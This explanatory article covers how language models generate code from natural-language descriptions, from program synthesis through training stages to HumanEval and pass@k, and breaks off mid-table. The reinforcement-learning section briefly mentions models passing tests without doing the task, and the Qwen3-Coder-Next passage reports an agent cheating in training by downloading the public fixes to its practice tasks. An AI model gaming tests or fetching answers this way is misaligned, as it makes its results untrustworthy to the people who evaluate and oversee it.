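# How language models write code from natural-language specifications, and how useful the results are

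## What it means to generate code from a description

Code generation from natural language means automatically producing a computer program from an everyday-language description of what it should do. Since 2021, the usual tool has been a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text. For example, a person writes "add one to every number in this list", and the model returns a line or two of Python code that does so. Newer systems can take a bug report about a large existing program and return edits to its files.

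The older name for the general problem is program synthesis. In *Program Synthesis*, Gulwani, Polozov and Singh (2017) define it as the task of automatically finding a program that satisfies a user's intent, expressed as some form of specification. They distinguish a synthesizer, which has to search among possible programs for one that fits, from a compiler, which translates code in which a programmer has already fixed every step. The definition's distinction between intent and specification matters because a program can meet the specification and still not do what the user wanted.

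### Forms of specification

A specification states what a program should do and need not hint at how to do it. *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1978) describes it as a way to express a program's purpose without giving an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure for achieving that purpose. In practice, specifications vary considerably in how much of the procedure they include.

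The description given to a model can be a docstring, which is a short explanation in ordinary language at the top of a function. A function is a named piece of program that takes inputs and returns a result. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) show a function named `incr_list` with the docstring "Return list with elements incremented by 1." Two worked examples follow, the first of which turns `[1, 2, 3]` into `[2, 3, 4]`. The model has to write the body of the function, which here is the single line `return [i + 1 for i in l]`.

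Contest problems are longer and much less direct. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reprints in full a problem called "Backspace" from the contest site Codeforces. Given two strings of letters, s and t, the program must determine whether someone typing s could end up with t by pressing Backspace instead of typing some of the letters. For example, "ababa" can become "ba" if Backspace replaces the first and fourth letters, but it cannot become "bb". The problem statement also specifies the input and output format, limits the strings to 100,000 letters and gives a few sample inputs with their correct answers. The program has two seconds to run, so one that tried every combination of keystrokes would fail on long strings even if its logic was sound. The contestant has to find the method unaided. It helps to notice that a Backspace usually removes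 two letters, the one not typed and the one before it, and that the strings are easier to compare from the end backwards.

An issue is an entry in a software project's list of bugs and requests. One might read, "Exporting a filtered table drops the last row." This describes only a symptom, so the developer must find the faulty file and work out from the existing code what a correct export looks like. Much of the information a specification needs is therefore in the project itself, not in the issue.

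A formal specification is in a mathematical language, so that a computer can check a program against it. Manna and Waldinger's opening example is the integer square root of a number n:

$$\text{find an integer } z \text{ such that } z^2 \le n < (z+1)^2, \text{ where } n \text{ is an integer and } n \ge 0.$$

For n = 10 the answer is 3, because 9 ≤ 10 < 16. The clause after "where" is the input condition, so the specification doesn't restrict the output when n is −4. Their specification of sorting has two output conditions, that the result is in order and that it is a rearrangement of the input list. The second is easy to forget, but without it a program that always returned an empty list would count as correct.

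### How a language model produces program text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a computational system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. After "So long and thanks for", for example, it should give "all" a high probability and "wasn't" a very low one. The model actually predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words and, in program text, also brackets, operators and stretches of blank space.

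A language model writes code one token at a time. Software around the model picks a token according to the model's predicted probabilities, appends it to the text so far and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or generation reaches another stopping point the operators chose. Chen and colleagues, for instance, stopped their model when it began a new function, because it would otherwise have continued writing the file.

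Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt yields the same text every time, as the textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* explains. It is more common to draw each token at random in proportion to its probability, so repeated runs on one prompt usually give different results. Each complete program generated this way is called a sample.

A setting with the name temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The model first computes a score s(w) for each token w. The software then converts scores into probabilities, and the temperature T enters at that point, in the formula that the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture gives:

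$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{s(w')/T}}$$

The textbook chapter works through a toy vocabulary of four tokens at T = 1. Putting the same four scores through the formula at a lower and a higher temperature gives:

| Next token | Score | T = 0.2 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| your | 0.1 | under 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
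| that | −0.5 | under 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which is why researchers call greedy decoding "temperature 0". Programs sampled at a low temperature tend to be similar, and they vary more as the temperature rises.

None of this is specific to English, and it suits program text well. After `for (i=0;i<10` a programmer nearly always types `;i++) {`. *On the Naturalness of Software* measured how predictable code is, using a much cruder kind of language model that only counts how often short runs of tokens occur. It reported cross-entropy, which is roughly the average surprise per token in bits. A value of 8 bits corresponds to a choice among 256 equally likely tokens, and 2 bits to a choice among four. English came out a little under 8 bits, and some Java code under 2. A good share of Java's regularity must come from the habits of particular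 projects rather than from the language's rigid grammar, because a model fitted to one Java project predicted unseen parts of that project better than it predicted other Java projects.

To go from finishing a line of code to writing a program from a description, a model needs training text in which descriptions appear next to code. Such text is plentiful. Programmers write comments and docstrings beside the functions they describe, and tutorials and question-and-answer sites alternate between prose and code. Jurafsky and Martin explain that answers are probable continuations of questions because the training text contains so many questions followed by answers. A function body is likewise a probable continuation of its docstring. Chen and colleagues noticed that GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose language model of 2020, could write simple programs from docstrings although nobody had explicitly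 trained it to generate code.

The loop of prediction and sampling does not run the program or compare its behaviour with the description. It uses only probabilities, and although a probable program is often correct, it can still be wrong.

### How a change becomes part of a piece of software

Developers keep a project's files and their earlier versions in a repository. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, describe the usual workflow on GitHub, a large site that hosts repositories. Somebody opens an issue, and once people agree on what to do, a developer takes it on and creates a branch, a separate line of the code where she can work without disturbing anyone else. She saves her progress in commits, which she can undo later. Each commit bundles related changes with a brief description.

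She runs tests as she works. A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. For the list function above, one such test is `assert incr_list([1, 2, 3]) == [2, 3, 4]`, which halts with an error if the two sides differ. Chen and colleagues observe that projects usually accept new code only if it passes such tests, and that some teams write the tests before the code, so the tests act as a specification. A test covers only the inputs that somebody thought to include. Programming contests deliberately use this limit by showing contestants a few example tests and grading their programs on a larger hidden set.

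When the developer thinks the change is ready, she submits a pull request, which is a proposal to merge her branch into the main version of the project. Other developers then review the code, a step called code review, and may ask for changes. The project's maintainers decide whether to merge the pull request or reject it. From time to time, the project packages its current code as a release, with a version number and a list of changes. Users normally install releases, so they don't usually get the change until a release includes it.

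### Program synthesis before language models

By the late 1960s, researchers were trying to automate programming through deductive synthesis, in which the computer derives a program from a formal specification by proving a theorem. If the specification asks for a program that takes any input a meeting condition P and returns an output z that stands in relation R to a, the theorem is that for every a satisfying P(a), there is some z satisfying R(a, z). The proof must be constructive, meaning that it shows how to find z, not just that z exists. Manna and Waldinger write such proofs as a table of assertions and goals, with an extra column for the parts of the program derived so far. The derivation ends when a goal has been reduced to "true" and the entry beside it uses only operations in the target programming language. That entry is the finished program, and the proof guarantees that it satisfies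 the specification. According to Gulwani and colleagues, the method had two serious drawbacks. The search for a proof might take impractically long or never end, and a complete formal specification was often as complicated to write as the program itself.

Inductive synthesis starts from examples instead. Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, studied Microsoft Excel help forums and found that users most often explained what they wanted by showing an input and the desired output. His system took pairs such as "International Business Machines" and "IBM" and searched a small, purpose-built language of text operations for a program that matched, in this case a loop that collects capital letters. Many programs can match the same example. Taking the first letter of each word also yields "IBM", and the two rules give different results only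 on a name like "University of Michigan". Gulwani and colleagues estimated that there could be millions of programs consistent with the single pair "John Smith" and "Smith, J.". Excel has included a descendant of this system, called Flash Fill, since its 2013 version. As *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) describes, Flash Fill ranks the matching programs, picks the most plausible and previews its output on the remaining rows, where the user can spot a wrong guess.

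### What changed when ordinary language became the input

Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) note in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* that earlier synthesis techniques largely targeted languages that were specific to one domain or designed for synthesis, and mostly could not handle Python or C++. A language model can write Python because it processes code as a sequence of tokens, just as it processes English. It learns the grammar, common libraries and usual style from its training data, so nobody has to encode the grammar. The user can describe the program in a sentence or two, perhaps with two or three examples, instead of writing a set of logical conditions.

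A program sampled from a language model comes with no guarantee that it does what the description asks. By contrast, a program derived from a proof satisfies its formal specification, and a Flash Fill program at least reproduces the examples the user typed in. A computer also can't check a program against an English sentence as directly as it can check one against $z^2 \le n < (z+1)^2$, and Gulwani and colleagues had already described informal specifications as highly ambiguous. So somebody has to judge whether the program is correct once it exists, by running tests on it or reading it.

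### From Codex to coding agents

OpenAI published Codex on 7 July 2021. Chen and colleagues describe it as a GPT language model trained further on public code from GitHub. A separate production version already powered GitHub Copilot, which Demirer and colleagues call the first widely adopted coding assistant based on a language model. They date its launch to June 2022. Copilot began as an autocomplete tool that suggested the next lines as a developer typed, which the developer could accept or ignore.

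In February 2022, the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaCode, a research system for programming contest problems. It wrote whole programs from problem statements several paragraphs long, generating a great many candidate programs and submitting only a few. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, developers began to describe what they needed in a chat window and copy the answer into their files. In September 2023, Copilot and Cursor, a code editor with AI features, brought the chat inside the editor.

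The next step was the coding agent, a model that reads files, edits them, runs commands and tests, and continues based on the results. Interactive agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, spread from early 2025. The developer describes a task, then follows the work as it happens and approves or corrects the edits. An autonomous agent works alone for longer and returns a finished proposal, typically a pull request. OpenAI launched a cloud-based one on 16 May 2025 and called it Codex, reusing the name of its 2021 model. GitHub introduced its own three days later. A developer assigns it an issue, as she would a colleague, and gets a notification when the pull request is ready for review. By May 2026 the distinction between the two kinds of agent had become less clear. Codex and Claude Code could both work either way, and Demirer and colleagues distinguish the two kinds mainly by how complex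 the task is and how closely the developer supervises it.

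## How models are trained to write code

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine the probabilities it computes, to reduce a measure of error. Developers now usually train coding models in four stages. The first three use general text, then a large amount of code, then instructions paired with good solutions. In the fourth, the model writes programs, software runs them against tests, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like those that passed. The 2021 model Codex went through only the first two stages, while a variant called Codex-S also went through the third.

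### Pretraining and further training on code

Pretraining uses a very large mixture of text, often with some public code in it. For a text of T tokens, training minimises the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where θ stands for the parameters and $x_t$ for the token at position t. Each term measures how badly the model predicted the token that actually came next. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.44, the term is 0.82 (with natural logarithms), and at a probability of 0.9 it is only 0.11. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies its own answers.

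Even a small share of code in the pretraining text makes a model better at programming. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-J, an open model whose pretraining text was about 8% GitHub code. It solved 11% of their short Python problems, while GPT models of similar size solved almost none.

The second stage trains the model in the same way on different text. For Codex, OpenAI took models from the GPT-3 family and trained them further on 100 billion tokens of Python. In May 2020, the team collected 179 GB of unique Python files, each under 1 MB, from 54 million public GitHub repositories. They removed files that looked machine-generated, files whose lines averaged more than 100 characters or included one longer than 1,000, and files with a low share of letters and digits. That left 159 GB. Filters like these remove data tables and compressed scripts, but they don't check whether the code works, so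 buggy files can stay in.

The team also added tokens for runs of spaces, because GPT-3's vocabulary suited English and needed many tokens to represent the indentation that Python depends on. The new tokens let the model represent the same code with about 30% fewer tokens.

The Codex models ranged from 12 million to 12 billion parameters. Their loss on unseen code fell smoothly with size, in proportion to $N^{-0.13}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters excluding those that encode the vocabulary. Increasing $N$ tenfold therefore cut the loss by about 26%.

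To the team's surprise, a model already trained on English text learned faster than one trained from scratch but ended up no better at following docstrings, possibly because the code dataset was so large. Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Code Llama* that, for a given training budget, starting from Meta's general model Llama 2 worked better than training the same architecture on code alone. The two findings are probably compatible, since a head start helps more when the training budget is fixed.

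### Filling in the middle

A model trained this way sees only what comes before the point where it is writing. Programmers, however, often add code between existing lines, and the lines below the cursor can matter as much as those above. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, solved this by rearranging the training text and leaving the model itself alone. They cut a document at two random places into a prefix, a middle and a suffix, then moved the middle to the end. Take this function:

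```
def mean(numbers):
    total = sum(numbers)
    return total / len(numbers)
```

If the cuts fall on either side of `sum(numbers)`, the model trains on the following text, in which special tokens stand where the words in parentheses are:

```
(prefix starts) def mean(numbers):
    total = 
(suffix starts)
    return total / len(numbers)
(middle starts) sum(numbers) (end)
```

The loss is still next-token prediction. But by the time the model reaches the middle it has already read the suffix, so it learns

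$$p_\theta(\text{middle} \mid \text{prefix}, \text{suffix}).$$

The editor sends the model the text before the cursor, the text after it, and a token that marks the start of the middle section. The model then writes until it produces the end token, which signals that it has joined the two sides.

Bavarian and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, up to 6.9 billion parameters, with half of the documents rearranged to teach the models to fill in missing text, and again with none rearranged. Both versions had the same loss when predicting text from left to right. Adding the skill later by fine-tuning a finished model took a lot of extra computation to reach a similar level, so they recommended including it from the start. The makers of most later open code models did so. Meta left it out of its 34-billion-parameter Code Llama, then added it to the 70-billion-parameter version because users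 had often asked for it.

### Fine-tuning on instructions and solutions

A model that has only read files will continue a file. To make it answer a request, developers fine-tune it on pairs of an instruction x and a solution y, minimising

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The sum runs only over the solution's tokens, so the model learns to write the solution and not the instruction. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning.

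Codex-S is an early example of a model trained on code chosen to match its task. Chen and colleagues suspected that much of the Python on GitHub, which includes configuration files, class definitions and one-off scripts, had little to do with writing a function from a docstring. They therefore built a training set of standalone functions. They took 10,000 problems from contest and interview-practice sites and used the problem statements as docstrings. Another 40,000 came from open-source projects. The team ran each project's tests, recorded the inputs and outputs of every function called, and turned these records into unit tests.

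Some of these problems were inevitably flawed, for example because the docstring left out something the tests required. So the team had the largest Codex write 100 programs for each problem and dropped the problem if none passed. This filter also removes sound problems that are too hard, so Codex-S trained only on problems that Codex could already solve at least sometimes. The training still broadened the range of problems the model could solve, rather than only making it more reliable on the same ones. The share of test problems with at least one correct program among 100 samples rose by an average of 15.1 percentage points across model sizes, while the share solved with a single sample rose by 6.5 points.

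Good pairs of questions and solutions are expensive if professional programmers have to write them, so Rozière and colleagues used models for nearly all of the work. Llama 2 generated 62,000 interview-style questions, and removing duplicates left about 52,000. The smallest Code Llama then wrote unit tests and ten solutions for each question, and the first solution to pass the tests went into the training set. Only about 14,000 questions got a passing solution. Because the same model wrote both the tests and the solutions, a misreading of the question could appear in both and go unnoticed.

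### Reinforcement learning from test results

Fine-tuning needs a solution to imitate. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score an attempt, and for code a computer can do the scoring by running tests. The objective is to maximise the expected reward

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x, y)].$$

Training draws a task x from the collection D, has the model write an attempt y, computes the attempt's reward R, and adjusts the model's parameters to raise the average reward. R may be 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, or it may be the share of tests passed. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes a small setup that uses the share of tests passed, in which a 9-billion-parameter model makes eight attempts at each task.

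Training commonly turns rewards into adjustments by comparing each attempt's reward with the average for its task. Suppose the reward is the fraction of tests passed, and two of eight attempts pass all ten tests while the other six pass only four. The average reward is 0.55, so the two good attempts score +0.45 and the others −0.15. Training makes the tokens in the good attempts more likely and those in the others less likely. If all eight do equally well, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that task, so tasks that are far too easy or far too hard waste computation.

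Unlike the earlier stages, this one rewards an unusual program as much as a conventional one if it passes the tests. A program that fails earns little or nothing, even if it looks natural. Training therefore depends heavily on the quality of the tests. A model can learn to write programs that pass them without doing the task. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that when practice repositories are built carelessly, some never run the intended tests.

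### Open code models from 2023 and 2024

OpenAI did not release Codex's parameters or its training data. Several groups then built code models that anyone could download. These models are now outdated, but they show how training methods developed.

*StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 15.5 billion parameters built by an open collaboration called BigCode. The base model was trained on 1 trillion tokens, all from repositories whose licences permit broad reuse. Programmers could check whether the collection included their code and have it removed, and 44 had done so by the time the team processed the data. The cleaning involved more manual inspection than Codex's did. Eighteen volunteers looked through samples from 300 file types, and the team excluded 36 of those types. For web pages, the team kept only files in which visible text made up at least a fifth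 of the code. Together with other filters, this cut the HTML from 147 GB to 29 GB. The team then trained the base model on a final 35 billion tokens of Python to produce StarCoder.

Code Llama, released in August 2023, is a version of Llama 2 with further training. Most versions trained on another 500 billion tokens, of which 85% were code, 8% were text about code, and 7% were ordinary text to preserve the model's language ability. A short extra stage of training on longer texts raised the amount the model could take in at once from Llama 2's 4,096 tokens to as many as 100,000, enough for many files.

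*DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) introduced models that a Chinese company trained from scratch for software work, in sizes up to 33 billion parameters, according to *Large Language Models for Code Summarization* (2024). StarCoder's successor followed a month later, with a training set of more than 900 billion tokens, according to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024). By September 2024 the amounts were much larger. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) describes training on 5.2 trillion tokens of single files, then on about 300 billion tokens of longer material that groups files from the same repository, followed by instruction tuning. The repository stage lets a model learn that a function called in one file is defined in another.

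### Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open-weight model of 2026

*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Cao, Chen et al., 2026) describes a model that Alibaba's Qwen team built for coding agents. It has 80 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token, so it takes relatively little computation to run. The team started from a general model, Qwen3-Next, and gave it midtraining, a long stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Midtraining has become common, and *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) lists GLM-5, Kimi-Dev and Composer 2 among the models that went through it.

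Midtraining for this model used trillions of tokens, about 600 billion of them from whole repositories, and the model could read 262,144 tokens at once. The team also rewrote pull requests as exercises, each giving the issue or the pull request's description, then the code before the change, then the edit. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but the order of the text means the model is trained to predict the edit after reading the description and the original code.

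Reinforcement learning requires tasks that a computer can run, and producing them was a large part of the work. The team built about 808,000 tasks from real pull requests across nearly 53,000 repositories, each with a script that had to distinguish the faulty code from the fixed code. They made about 852,000 more by planting bugs in working code. They kept a planted bug only if it made existing tests fail and removing it made those tests pass again.

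After fine-tuning, the team trained four specialist versions: one for web pages, one for working inside various editors and command-line tools, one for self-contained problems and one for repairs in large repositories. For self-contained problems, models wrote the tests as well as the solutions, and the team kept the tests on which independently generated solutions agreed most. The team rewarded the repository specialist for completing the task and penalized it for running out of turns and for malformed commands. During training, its average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130. Finally, the team distilled the four specialists into one model by training it to reproduce what they could do.

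The repository specialist also learned to cheat. Each practice repository comes from a project whose real fix is public, so the team had removed the links and later versions that could reveal it. As training went on, the agent retrieved the fix by reconnecting the repository to GitHub or downloading the project's history with other commands. The team then blocked any command that combined a repository address with a download tool. They left the network on because the agent needed it for legitimate work such as installing packages. When they read through the attempts afterwards, they found that the cheating had almost stopped.

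A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, context and a working loop. Cao and colleagues found that training in one harness transferred poorly to others, so they varied the format of tool commands during training. With the same amount of data, training on more formats gave better results.

### Whether specialised models still differ from general ones

In 2023, training mainly on Python enabled a 7-billion-parameter version of Code Llama to solve more short Python problems than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, a general-purpose model.

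The cleanest recent comparison of a code model with a general one is between Qwen3-Coder-Next and Qwen3-Next, which share a base model. The code model did better on hard contest problems (a Codeforces rating of 2100 against 1875) and on a test of editing code in several languages (66% against 53%). It did slightly worse on EvalPlus, a test of writing short functions. Its general knowledge was barely different, and it was a good deal better at competition mathematics. The extra training therefore didn't produce a narrow model, which is a reason to doubt that code models are still a distinct kind of model.

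The strongest coding models are general ones. Qwen3-Coder-Next, Alibaba's specialized coding model, scored about 71% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues, while Anthropic's general model Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 78%. Qwen3-Coder-Next's makers acknowledge a gap on large, complex tasks. Alibaba later released a general model with 27 billion parameters that also processes images, and The Decoder's *Qwen3.6-27B beats much larger predecessor on most coding benchmarks* reports that it scored 77.2% on the same benchmark. The two Qwen models are not quite comparable, because the newer one uses all its parameters for every token and Qwen3-Coder-Next uses only some of them. In July 2026, Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) described the coding performance of Kimi K3, a very large open-weight general model, as comparable to that of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's leading model.

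Specialised models can also be worse at doing what the user asks. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely agents followed written instructions during coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88 and the open general model GLM 5.1 scored 85, while Qwen3-Coder-Next was in a group that scored 57 to 60. That group also included general models such as Kimi K2.6, so specialisation can't be the whole explanation. The results of *C3-Bench* (2026) suggest missing training data instead. In its tasks, a model has to fill a gap in code in a particular way, and open code models did much worse than proprietary ones. Fine-tuning an older Qwen coder on 200,000 examples of these requests brought it to the top of the benchmark.

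The remaining differences between code models and general frontier models are mostly practical. A small code model is cheap and fast, can run on a company's own machines, and can usually fill in the middle of existing code for autocomplete. General frontier models have adopted the other methods used to train code models.

### Why a model imitates the code around it

The pretraining loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies in the training text. The best prediction after buggy code is therefore whatever usually follows it, which is often more buggy code. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of files come from careful programmers, who get 5% of functions wrong, and 20% from careless ones, who get 40% wrong. With no other information, the next function has a 12% chance of being wrong. If the file already contains one wrong function, the probability that its author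 is careless rises from 20% to 67%, and the chance that the next function is wrong rises to 28%. A model that predicts such files perfectly will also get the next function wrong 28% of the time, even if it is capable of writing it correctly.

Chen and colleagues tested how buggy examples in a prompt affect the code Codex writes. They wrote a subtly wrong solution to each of 30 problems. One solution was supposed to sort the letters within each word, but a single wrong variable name made it sort the whole sentence. They then gave Codex new problems, each preceded by three solved examples that were either all correct or all subtly wrong. In some runs, they added a comment telling the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs.

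Codex wrote worse programs when its prompt contained buggy examples, and a comment telling it to write correct code helped only a little. The gap between its results with buggy and correct examples grew with model size. A larger model is better at writing correct code, but it is also better at picking up what sort of file it is in. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* considers it unlikely that strange input had confused the model, because such mistakes are common on GitHub. It calls the result misalignment, because the model could do what the user wanted but did something else. Part of this argument assumes that a little fine-tuning would have taught Codex to recognise the instruction.

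Other models of the period had the same weakness. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (Dinh, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that one suspicious line in the existing code cut the pass rate of a 2-billion-parameter model by more than half.

Later training should weaken the habit of matching bad code. Fine-tuning trains the model on good solutions instead of typical continuations, and reinforcement learning doesn't reward it for matching a bad file. Pull-request data may help even at the prediction stage, because in that data a bug is likely to be followed by its fix.

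Models often reproduce programmers' past bugs when completing code, though most of the evidence concerns older models. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models, up to OpenAI's GPT-4o of 2024, on places where programmers had once made mistakes. The models wrote about as many buggy completions as correct ones, and 44% of the bugs were identical to the original ones. A model can reproduce a bug from its training data even when the prompt contains none, so this test doesn't fully separate memorized bugs from those copied from the prompt. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) separates them better by checking what the training data contained. The data included more fixes than bugs overall, but the models still produced the buggy versions more often, especially when the data contained only the bug.

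*Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) describes an example close to the Codex experiment. GPT-4o had to adapt code to a new project, but the code contained a plus sign where a different operator belonged. The plus sign looked plausible beside the neighbouring lines, and GPT-4o kept it with a probability of practically 100%. When the researchers blanked out the operator, GPT-4o filled in the correct one. It also corrected the operator when they replaced it with a minus sign, which looked out of place. A 2024 model could therefore repair a conspicuous bug in its prompt but still copy a plausible one, even though it could fill in the correct operator when none was given. How often the agents of late 2026 do the same is an open question.

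## Functional correctness and the pass@k measure

Researchers comparing models that write code need to know which programs are correct, but reading them all is rarely practical. To evaluate Codex, Chen and colleagues sampled 200 programs for each of 164 problems, or 32,800 programs per model and setting. A computer can instead assess each program by comparing its text with a known solution or by running it and checking the results.

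### Why similar text is weak evidence

BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation, compares texts. It counts how many short runs of tokens a candidate shares with a reference:

$$\text{BLEU} = B\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the candidate's sequences of n consecutive tokens that also occur in the reference. B is a penalty for short candidates, equal to $e^{1-r/l}$ if the candidate's length l is below the reference's length r, and 1 otherwise.

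Suppose the task is to decide whether n is a prime number, and the reference solution is this:

```
if n < 2:
    return False
for d in range(2, n):
    if n % d == 0:
        return False
return True
```

One candidate is the same program without its first two lines. It looks fine but reports that 1 is prime, because the loop has nothing to try and the program falls through to `return True`. Another candidate is correct and looks quite different:

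```
return n > 1 and all(n % d != 0 for d in range(2, int(n ** 0.5) + 1))
```

If every name, number and symbol counts as a token, the wrong program scores 0.72 and the correct program scores 0.27. All the wrong program's runs of tokens occur in the reference, so it loses points only for being short.

Codex made this mistake in three of the eight samples that Chen and colleagues print for a similar problem. Those three have the loop without the check, although the docstring gives the answer for 1 as an example. Chen and colleagues also computed BLEU for all the samples from their largest model. The scores of right and wrong programs overlapped so heavily that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones.

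### Passing tests, meeting the specification and pleasing the user

The alternative is functional correctness, which means that a program meets its specification. In practice, researchers count a program as correct if it passes a set of unit tests, much as software teams test new code before accepting it.

A program can pass the tests without meeting the specification. The faulty prime checker, for example, passes any set of tests that leaves out 1 and smaller numbers. Even a correct program may not be what the user wanted. The reference solution above meets the specification, but it tries every possible divisor, so at ten million divisions a second it would need about three years to check a 15-digit prime. That is too slow for a user who wanted to check such numbers but didn't think to say so.

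A reasonable program can also fail. One problem, reprinted in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026), calls for the "even digits" between two numbers. For 10 and 14, many people would answer 10, 12 and 14. The expected answer is an empty list, because a digit is a single figure from 0 to 9. An example in the docstring makes this clear, but without it a failed test would reflect the wording more than the programmer's skill.

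### HumanEval and MBPP

HumanEval is a set of 164 Python problems that OpenAI published with Codex. Each problem has a function signature (the line that names the function and its inputs), a docstring, a reference solution and tests, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on much of GitHub, where solutions to existing problems are common. For example, more than ten public repositories held solutions to Codeforces problems.

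In the problem `longest`, for example, the model receives a function signature and a docstring. The function must return the longest string in a list, the first one if several tie, or `None` if the list is empty. The model writes the function body, and the grading software runs the function in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or malicious code can do no harm, and compares its outputs with the expected ones.

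One of Codex's eight printed samples is `return max(strings, key=len) if strings else None`, which is correct. Another sorts the strings by length and returns the last. That works for "a", "bb", "ccc", but for "a", "b", "c" it returns "c" instead of "a", because Python's sort leaves ties in their original order. A third starts from the first string in the list, so it crashes when the list is empty. Three of the eight samples passed.

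MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) came out the same year in Austin and colleagues' *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*. It is larger and simpler, with 974 short tasks for beginners. Each task has a one- or two-sentence description and three tests.

### Defining and estimating pass@k

Since repeated samples differ, a score has to state how many attempts the model gets. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples passes all the tests of a problem, averaged over the problems in the benchmark. If each sample passes with probability p, independently of the others, then for one problem

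$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

The value of p is unknown, so it has to be estimated. Drawing k samples and checking whether any passes gives only a yes or no for each problem, so the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number of samples, n, and counted the number that passed, c. They then calculated the probability that a random choice of k from those n would include at least one that passed.

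There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose k samples from n. A choice contains no success only if all k come from the n − c failures, which can happen in $\binom{n-c}{k}$ ways. The estimate is therefore

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

With n = 10, c = 3 and k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten samples, and 21 of them contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.917. If fewer than k samples failed, every choice includes a success and the estimate is 1.

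Putting the observed share c/n into the first formula instead gives estimates that are too low on average. For the same numbers, the result is 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832. If the true p is 0.3, this is the correct pass@5, but only because the batch happened to contain exactly three successes. Other batches of ten will contain more or fewer, and over all possible batches the estimates average 0.760. The curve $1-(1-p)^k$ flattens as p rises, so batches with too few successes lower the estimate more than batches with too many raise it.

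The counting formula has no such bias, as a short calculation shows. Write q for 1 − p, the chance that a sample fails. The number of successes c follows a binomial distribution, so the expected value of the fraction is

$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\sum_{c=0}^{n-k}p^c q^{n-c}\binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{k}.$$

The products $\binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{k}$ and $\binom{n}{k}\binom{n-k}{c}$ are equal, because both count the ways to pick one group of c and a separate group of k out of n. Substituting one for the other leaves

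$$q^k\sum_{c=0}^{n-k}p^c q^{n-k-c}\binom{n-k}{c} = q^k.$$

The last sum is 1 because it adds up every probability in a binomial distribution with n − k draws. The average estimate is therefore exactly $1-(1-p)^k$.

With n = 200 and k = 100, the binomial coefficients run to 59 digits, which causes trouble for ordinary computer arithmetic. Chen and colleagues published a few lines of code that multiply small factors instead:

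$$1-\prod_{i=n-c+1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{i}\right)$$

For the example, the product is 3/8 × 4/9 × 5/10 = 1/12, which again gives 0.917.

### Which k fits which use

Pass@1 fits a chat assistant that gives one answer or an agent that submits one pull request. A small k, such as 3 or 10, fits an editor that shows several suggestions, provided the developer reads them all and recognises a good one. Pass@100 is realistic only where something can check a hundred programs, such as an existing test suite. Otherwise it is an upper limit, because it assumes that a correct sample is always chosen if there is one. The next section covers how to choose well without the hidden tests.

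The best sampling temperature also depends on k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature produces more varied programs, which makes it more likely that at least one of a hundred is correct.

A model's pass@1 on a whole benchmark doesn't determine its pass@100, because problems differ so much in difficulty. Chen and colleagues give the single-sample success rates of the largest Codex on three HumanEval problems. Applying the formula to those rates gives the other columns here:

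| Problem | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to each number in a list | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
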